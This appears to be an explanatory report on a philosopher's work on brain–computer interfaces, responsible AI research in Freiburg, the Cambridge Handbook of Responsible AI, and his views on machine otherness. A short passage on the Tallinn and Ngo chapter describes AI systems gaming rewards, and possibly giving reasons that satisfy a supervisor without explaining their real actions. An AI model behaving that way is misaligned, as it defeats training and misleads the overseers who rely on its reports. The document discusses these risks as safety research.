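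The entry on autonomy is the most original and also the most open to objection. They think it is too simple to demand that the human part stay in charge of a machine part so closely joined to it. They ask instead whether users experience their behaviour as self-endorsed. But a device that quietly influenced a user's intentions might leave that experience intact, because it had helped to make her want what she did. The test is therefore least reliable in the case they fear most. The entry on understandability helps, since a user who knows that her device can affect planning has a reason to check, but she would still need evidence besides how her actions feel.

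They add three wider concerns: who gets access to the devices, who can use the data, and whether users can trust the device and themselves. On data, they propose that a prosthesis that interprets brain activity should count as part of the patient and have the same legal protection as the rest of the person.

### The wheelchair that finds its own way

Essmann and Müller raise an objection to their own approach, which uses well-being as the standard. A device might increase a user's well-being while taking away some of their agency, and agency seems valuable in itself.

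Their example is a BCI-controlled wheelchair that navigates to the user's workplace by itself. It lets her get to work and earn her own money, which clearly improves her well-being. But she no longer plans the route or steers, and she may not experience the journey as something she is doing. They call this a "capability tradeoff", because she gains mobility but gives up control over her movements.

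Rammert's dimensions describe how much of the action she hands over to the wheelchair. If she directs every turn, the wheelchair takes over only the effective part. If she only names a destination, it takes over the regulative part too. If the device began to influence where she wanted to go, the handover would extend to the intentional part. A robotic arm that completes a grasp for its user is a milder case, and Essmann and Müller find it acceptable as long as the arm broadly does what the user intends.

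Whether a self-navigating wheelchair takes control away from its user depends on what it is compared with. A woman who couldn't travel alone before loses nothing by getting one. She has less control only when compared with using a wheelchair she steers herself. Her practical question is which of the two to have, or whether she can switch between them. A taxi passenger also gives up control of the route, but nobody worries about it because she can tell the driver to stop.

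Essmann and Müller give two replies to the objection. The first is that "natural" agency is hard to define, since technology and institutions have always influenced what people intend. This is true but doesn't help them much, because they describe the wheelchair user's loss as a loss of part of her natural agency and so rely on the notion they have just called unclear. They could avoid relying on that notion by treating control over one's own movements as one more capability and comparing it with the others.

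They then say that a user may at some point give up too much, for instance if a device strongly influences her decisions or the way she forms intentions. They treat where that point lies as a normative question for ethical, legal, social and political debate. It is reasonable not to fix one limit for every user. But they also call cyberbilities a potential "safeguard" against unacceptable tradeoffs, which overstates what the list can do. Its items aren't ranked, so it can't be used to determine whether a gain in social life outweighs a loss of autonomy. It can usefully help a doctor or a designer notice the tradeoff, but someone else has to decide whether it is acceptable.

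The abstract of an earlier version, a January 2021 talk with the same title (BrainLinks-BrainTools, *AI-supported Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Emergence of "Cyberbilities"*, 2021), proposes to evaluate interventions by "net-positive well-being trade-offs". The self-navigating wheelchair easily passes that test. The published chapter allows for losses of agency that no gain in well-being would justify, which is more plausible but harder to apply.

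The chapter is conceptual, with no experiments or interviews. Essmann and Müller wrote the list with a future, highly invasive technology in mind.

### Brain interfaces by 2026

Part of that future has since arrived. Patients with spinal cord injuries, the motor neuron disease ALS and locked-in syndrome have regained communication and movement through BCIs, according to Geneva Academy's *Delivering Responsible Neurotechnologies Governance* (2026). The June 2026 essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a speech system that Willett and colleagues published in 2023. Electrodes record activity in the brain areas that control speech movements, a neural network estimates which speech sounds the patient is trying to make, and a language model turns these into sentences. The system produced 62 words a minute, compared with 10 to 15 for most older communication aids, but got about one word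 in four wrong.

According to the essay, such a decoder is "merely restoring a broken wire between intention and action", which is also Glannon's view. The speech system is a good test of this view because its language model's statistics help determine which words come out when the signal is ambiguous. The program thus contributes to how the patient says what she wants to say, which belongs to Rammert's regulative dimension. Essmann and Müller's account fits this better than the comparison with a wire.

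Adaptive deep brain stimulation goes further, because it adjusts the current in response to brain signals without any command from the patient. The essay describes its use against depression, where it acts on brain circuits involved in mood. Mood affects what people want to do, so this use comes close to the limit Essmann and Müller had in mind. But a depressed patient may need the stimulation to want anything at all, and the chapter offers no way to tell these cases apart.

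Others have applied the capability approach to BCIs, apparently independently. Jecker and Ko (2022), in *The Unique and Practical Advantages of Applying A Capability Approach*, propose two tests that any application must pass, one for a minimum threshold and one for flourishing. They later answered the objection that they confuse capabilities with abilities, a confusion Essmann and Müller take care to avoid. But their tests provide a standard for passing or failing an application, which the list of cyberbilities lacks.

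Müller's later work focuses more on the people who use the devices. He took part in a project on agency and BCIs with the University of Washington from 2020 to 2022, and PhilPeople lists a chapter by Vera Borrmann, Müller and others on conducting ethically sensitive interviews with users of neurotechnology. Such interviews could show whether users feel they are acting with a device or just going along with what it does.

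In July 2026 Ashouri, Weh and 15 colleagues, including Müller, published *Neurotechnology through the lens of users and as a novel field*, a review in which they ask developers to involve users much earlier. They cite Second Sight, a maker of retinal implants that stopped supporting its products in 2019. People who had the implants were left with almost no help until another company took over the technology in 2023. Their case supports the broad reading of hybrid agency better than the Tenerife flight does, because a company's decision put their vision at risk.

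## What did he do with Voeneky, Kellmeyer and Burgard on responsible AI?

The Second Sight case raises questions for lawyers and engineers as well as philosophers. Since 2018 Müller has worked on such questions with Silja Voeneky, an international lawyer; Philipp Kellmeyer, a neurologist and neuroethicist; and Wolfram Burgard, a roboticist. The four formed a research group at FRIAS and edited a handbook. They use "responsible AI" to mean AI that people develop and govern in ethically, legally and politically defensible ways.

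### The four members

Voeneky (also spelled Vöneky) works on international law and legal ethics at Freiburg's Institute of Public Law. She was still there in February 2024, when the university announced that she and Müller would take part in a public roundtable, *Künstliche Intelligenz als Herausforderung und Chance* ("AI as a challenge and an opportunity"). Before the group began, she had lectured at Cambridge, Harvard and Yale on catastrophic and existential risks in international law, according to the group's own page, FRIAS's *Responsible AI*. She made nearly all the press appearances listed on the page, and Müller made none.

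Kellmeyer worked in the neurosurgery department of Freiburg's medical centre. He had co-written a 2017 article in *Nature* on ethical priorities for neurotechnology and AI, and he and Müller had just published their paper on trust in rehabilitation robots. The University of Freiburg now lists him as a junior professor. Burgard, the only one of the four who mainly built AI systems, worked in Freiburg's computer science department and its Autonomous Intelligent Systems Lab. By 2022 he had moved to the Technical University of Nuremberg.

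The original project description, reprinted in FRIAS's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, shows Müller's share most clearly. The lawyers were to examine whether existing laws, treaties and codes of conduct could govern how people and intelligent systems interact and settle who is liable for harm. The technical work was to cover software and hardware safeguards for users. The philosophical task was to study how these systems affect ethical theories and "concepts of agency and action", which Müller was already doing for brain–computer interfaces.

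### From research focus to Saltus! group

The four began their joint work on responsible AI in autumn 2018 with a FRIAS research focus for 2018/19. This led to a "Saltus!" group, named after a university programme for interdisciplinary projects with strong innovative potential. FRIAS describes Müller's fellowship, from March 2019 to December 2021, in the same words as the group's project, so the fellowship was apparently his part of the joint work.

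The group wanted a framework for AI that would be ethically, legally and politically sustainable and still leave room for innovation. FRIAS presents this as an alternative to both the "disruptive AI" that big technology companies develop with little regulation and the "dystopic AI" that those in power use to control and coerce people. These two kinds can overlap, since a company that makes its money by monitoring people fits both descriptions. A state can also regulate companies strictly while using AI to control its own citizens.

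A joint public lecture in June 2019 was about whether there was a "European way" of dealing with AI responsibly. FRIAS lists it on 21 June without Müller and on 22 June with him. The second date is more likely, since the lecture belonged to a Saturday series and 22 June was a Saturday. Guests in the first year included the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who spoke on the precautionary principle, and the lawyer Benedikt Wolfers, who spoke with Burgard about self-driving vehicles.

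In June 2020 the group held an online conference, "Global Perspectives on Responsible AI", with speakers from Asia, Australia, the United States and Europe. Lawmakers took part alongside researchers in computer science, medicine, neuroscience, philosophy and law.

All four also won a grant from the Baden-Württemberg Stiftung for AI-TRUST, a project on interpretable AI for medicine, meaning systems whose results people can understand well enough to judge whether to rely on them. Müller, Voeneky and Kellmeyer won another grant, from the German research ministry, for DaDuHealth, which examined who should have access to health data for research, including data from the consumer health sector. Joachim Boldt, Müller's former colleague in medical ethics, also took part in DaDuHealth.

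Müller, Kellmeyer and Voeneky have continued to work together. The University of Freiburg names them among the eight principal investigators of ReScaLe, the household-robot project. Müller therefore has a leading role in the project, beyond the work package it assigns to Nexus Experiments.

### The Cambridge Handbook

The group planned to publish a book of more than 20 articles in six sections in 2021. *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* came out in October 2022 and is free to read online. Its table of contents lists 28 chapters in eight parts, including a part on liability that was not in the plan. Legal scholars wrote or co-wrote more than half of the chapters.

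| Part | Subject | An argument from one of its chapters |
|---|---|---|
| I | Foundations | How much risk an AI should take depends on whether it acts for one user or for a regulator |
| II | Approaches to governance | Society runs up an "intellectual debt" when it relies on AI results that nobody can explain |
| III | Liability | Liability for violations of fundamental rights is far less settled than liability for safety risks |
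| IV | Fairness and non-discrimination | Even a statistically correct profile can treat people unfairly |
| V | Data governance | Data protection should serve rights such as liberty and equality, not be a separate right |
| VI | Corporate governance | The law should not recognise AI systems as company directors |
| VII | Health care and neurotechnology | Human rights already cover mental privacy, but people need ways to enforce them |
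| VIII | Security and armed conflict | Autonomous weapons are a problem because they are unpredictable |

Each editor contributed a chapter, and Müller wrote his, on cyberbilities, with Essmann. All four signed the *Introduction* (Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues, 2022), in which they see large benefits in AI for health care, transport, the environment and security. They also warn that it can spread biases, undermine political debate and lead to autonomous weapons, and they see an urgent need for responsible governance. They agree as editors that this governance should support scientific and technological progress and the stability and flourishing of individuals and humanity.

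Few people would disagree with that. The editors ask for "proportional" approaches and leave proposals for specific rules to the contributors. They don't repeat the group's contrast with big technology companies and social control.

Müller's decision to edit a chapter shows only that he thought it worth publishing. He could not have agreed with all of the proposals, because some of them conflict. Matthias Paul considers the European Union's 2021 draft AI Act a suitable way to regulate finance. Voeneky and the mathematician Thorsten Schmidt think the draft is not enough for high-risk products, and would make companies pay a proportionate sum into a guarantee fund before selling one.

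### Two chapters on advanced AI

This matters most for two chapters on more advanced AI, whose concerns are quite different from Müller's. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote one of them. They want developers to build "delegate AIs", which have no goals of their own but can carry out any task people give them. According to Voeneky and colleagues' summary of the chapter, this is difficult because developers train AI systems by rewarding them, and the systems often learn to get the reward without doing the task. This can happen even when the reward comes from human feedback.

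Tallinn and Ngo propose supervising AI systems continuously and evaluating the reasons they give for their choices as well as the results. Since people may not be able to do this for very capable systems, developers could train AI systems to produce the reward signals for more advanced ones. But the supervising AI also has to be trained and could pick up the same fault. An AI could also learn to give reasons that satisfy its supervisor, whether or not they explain what it did.

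The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wrote the other chapter, a proposal for a global AI charter. He calls for worldwide safety standards for AI research and development, and for action to prevent an arms race as early as possible. He also wants researchers to avoid creating artificial consciousness, because a conscious machine might suffer and people could quickly make vast numbers of copies that suffer too. This argument requires only a real possibility that machines could be conscious. But while researchers disagree about what consciousness requires, it is hard to say which experiments Metzinger's rule would forbid.

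### The review and the EU AI Act

In a review for the journal *Prometheus*, Franklin (2023) calls the *Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* indispensable. Franklin sorts its chapters by six meanings of "responsible" that the philosopher Nicole Vincent distinguishes: having a good character, having duties that come with a role, being to blame for an outcome, causing it, having the mental capacity to be held responsible, and having to put things right (liability). The book doesn't use this scheme. Franklin thinks it pays most attention to liability, which makes sense given how many of its authors are lawyers.

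The scheme shows that the handbook's title covers different problems. A chapter on machines that make moral decisions is about what an AI could be responsible for, while a chapter on guarantee funds is about who pays when something goes wrong. However, Franklin mostly describes the chapters and seldom tests their arguments. Franklin also slightly misdescribes Essmann and Müller's chapter, giving "increasing cognitive capacities" as an example of a cyberbility, which is not on their list. Essmann and Müller ask whether a device improves a person's life, while Franklin is more interested in how person and device share responsibility.

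The handbook discusses the EU AI Act only as a draft. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and parts of several chapters are now out of date. Thomas Burri's explanation of the draft is now mainly useful for showing where the rules came from, and Paul's verdict applies to a text that lawmakers later changed. Christiane Wendehorst wanted lawmakers to negotiate the Act in close coordination with new liability rules for AI. They passed it without such rules, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew its separate proposal on AI liability.

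The Act doesn't, however, require the guarantee fund that Schmidt and Voeneky proposed. Unlike the 2021 draft, it sets safety obligations for the most capable general-purpose models, but these apply only to models offered in the EU, whereas Metzinger wanted worldwide standards. The Act also exempts systems for purely military use, so it doesn't cover most of the questions about weapons in the last part.

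### What Müller says in his own name

Müller's fullest statement of his own views on AI is "Maschinelle Alterität" ("Machine Otherness", 2022), the opening chapter of *Begegnungen mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* ("Encounters with Artificial Intelligence"), edited by Martin W. Schnell and Lukas Nehlsen. He wrote it early that year, before ChatGPT was released. He begins by agreeing with the group that the law needs adjusting, for example on data protection and weapons, and that society needs to discuss bias, global justice and what a good life is in a digital world. He then turns to whether an AI can be a rational or moral agent, a question he thinks has distracted philosophers.

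He objects that calling an AI an agent encourages people to credit it with human abilities. He thinks the word "autonomy" is especially harmful because it gives AI a lofty aura, although a machine's independence has little to do with a person's autonomy. He also argues, relying on Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, that the image of a mind without a body hides the industry behind AI, which exploits raw materials and people.

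This clearly differs from what he signed with the others. The group's project description calls intelligent systems "capable of autonomous behavior and self-learning", while Müller puts both "autonomous" and "self-learning" in quotation marks in his own chapter. The handbook includes a chapter on artificial moral agents by the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, and he cites an earlier book of hers as an example of the debate he finds distracting. His warning is sound if "autonomy" means giving oneself reasons and principles to live by. But engineers and lawyers often mean only that nobody steers the system at each step, and they need a word for that, especially when they write about weapons.

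Müller thinks people inevitably form social relationships with machines, so he doesn't conclude that AI is just another tool. He answers the objection that these relationships are only projection or deception by arguing that human beings are social by nature and extend their relationships to animals and things without a sharp boundary. He also draws on the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who argues that trust is the "default mode" in which people approach robots, so they already assume a social relationship when they start to interact.

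The American philosopher Don Ihde suggested that people meet some machines as a "quasi-other". Müller asks what the "quasi" means. People might be pretending, or they might be deceived by the machine. If they really treat it as an other, the "quasi" might be unnecessary. He thinks the puzzle comes from looking at the machine, and proposes asking instead how its peculiar otherness affects human beings, who need others to understand themselves.

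He finds this otherness in old stories. In Homer, the god Hephaestus makes golden women who can move, speak and work. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman*, the student Nathanael falls in love with Olimpia, who says little more than "ach!", and is horrified to find that she is a lifeless doll. Müller notes that men often imagine the machine as a woman. The pattern continues in computing. Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence on a party game in which guests guessed from written answers whether a hidden person was a man or a woman. In Turing's version, Müller remarks, the machine takes the woman's place. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist, was named after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller whom a professor remakes in Shaw's *Pygmalion*.

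Olimpia shows both the strength and the limit of Müller's approach. Nathanael supplies almost everything in the relationship, so studying his behaviour explains more than studying her mechanism. But his love turns to horror once he learns what she is, which shows that what a machine is matters to the people who live with it. It matters even more for Metzinger's worry, because a machine that could suffer would do so however people behaved towards it.

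The chapter also returns to Müller's theme of adaptation. He quotes an advertisement for a smartphone that adapts to its owner, "a phone like you", and argues that machines can become like us only if we become like them.

He also uses films as evidence. In September 2019 he led an evening of short science-fiction films about AI in Freiburg. BrainLinks-BrainTools' *KI Science Film on Tour in Freiburg* (2019) announced that he and the audience would discuss what science fiction can contribute to ethical reflection. In the 2022 chapter, he answers that films such as *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with the voice of his computer, can help people think about future technology, but he values them more for showing how closely people's lives are already bound up with machines.

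He was more concrete in a talk on 27 May 2026 at the Kulturscheune Ebnet, a cultural venue in Freiburg. The report of the talk gives no year, but BrainLinks-BrainTools' *News & Events* lists it with news from spring 2026. According to the University of Freiburg's *Spotlight*, he opened with the joke that AI "doesn't sweat like we do—or does it?" He then discussed the enormous amount of energy AI uses and clickworkers, the people in insecure jobs whose checking makes AI's results as good as they are. More than 80 people came, and many were more optimistic about the technology than he was.

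His third subject was writing. People may lose the skill if they leave it to machines, and the university's report adds that they may also give up part of their ability to think. His points about clickworkers and energy were already implicit in what he took from Crawford, but this one is closer to his work with Essmann on what people hand over to devices. How much a writer loses probably depends on which part of the work she hands over. Someone who works out an argument and lets a program correct the grammar has still done the thinking, but someone who asks for a finished essay may not have. It would take long-term studies of people who write with AI to find out whether such habits weaken thinking over time.

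Müller's next public lecture is again about relationships with machines. BrainLinks-BrainTools has announced it for 22 December 2026, as part of a series on the media of love. The title, "Roboter lieben", can mean either "loving robots" or "robots love".
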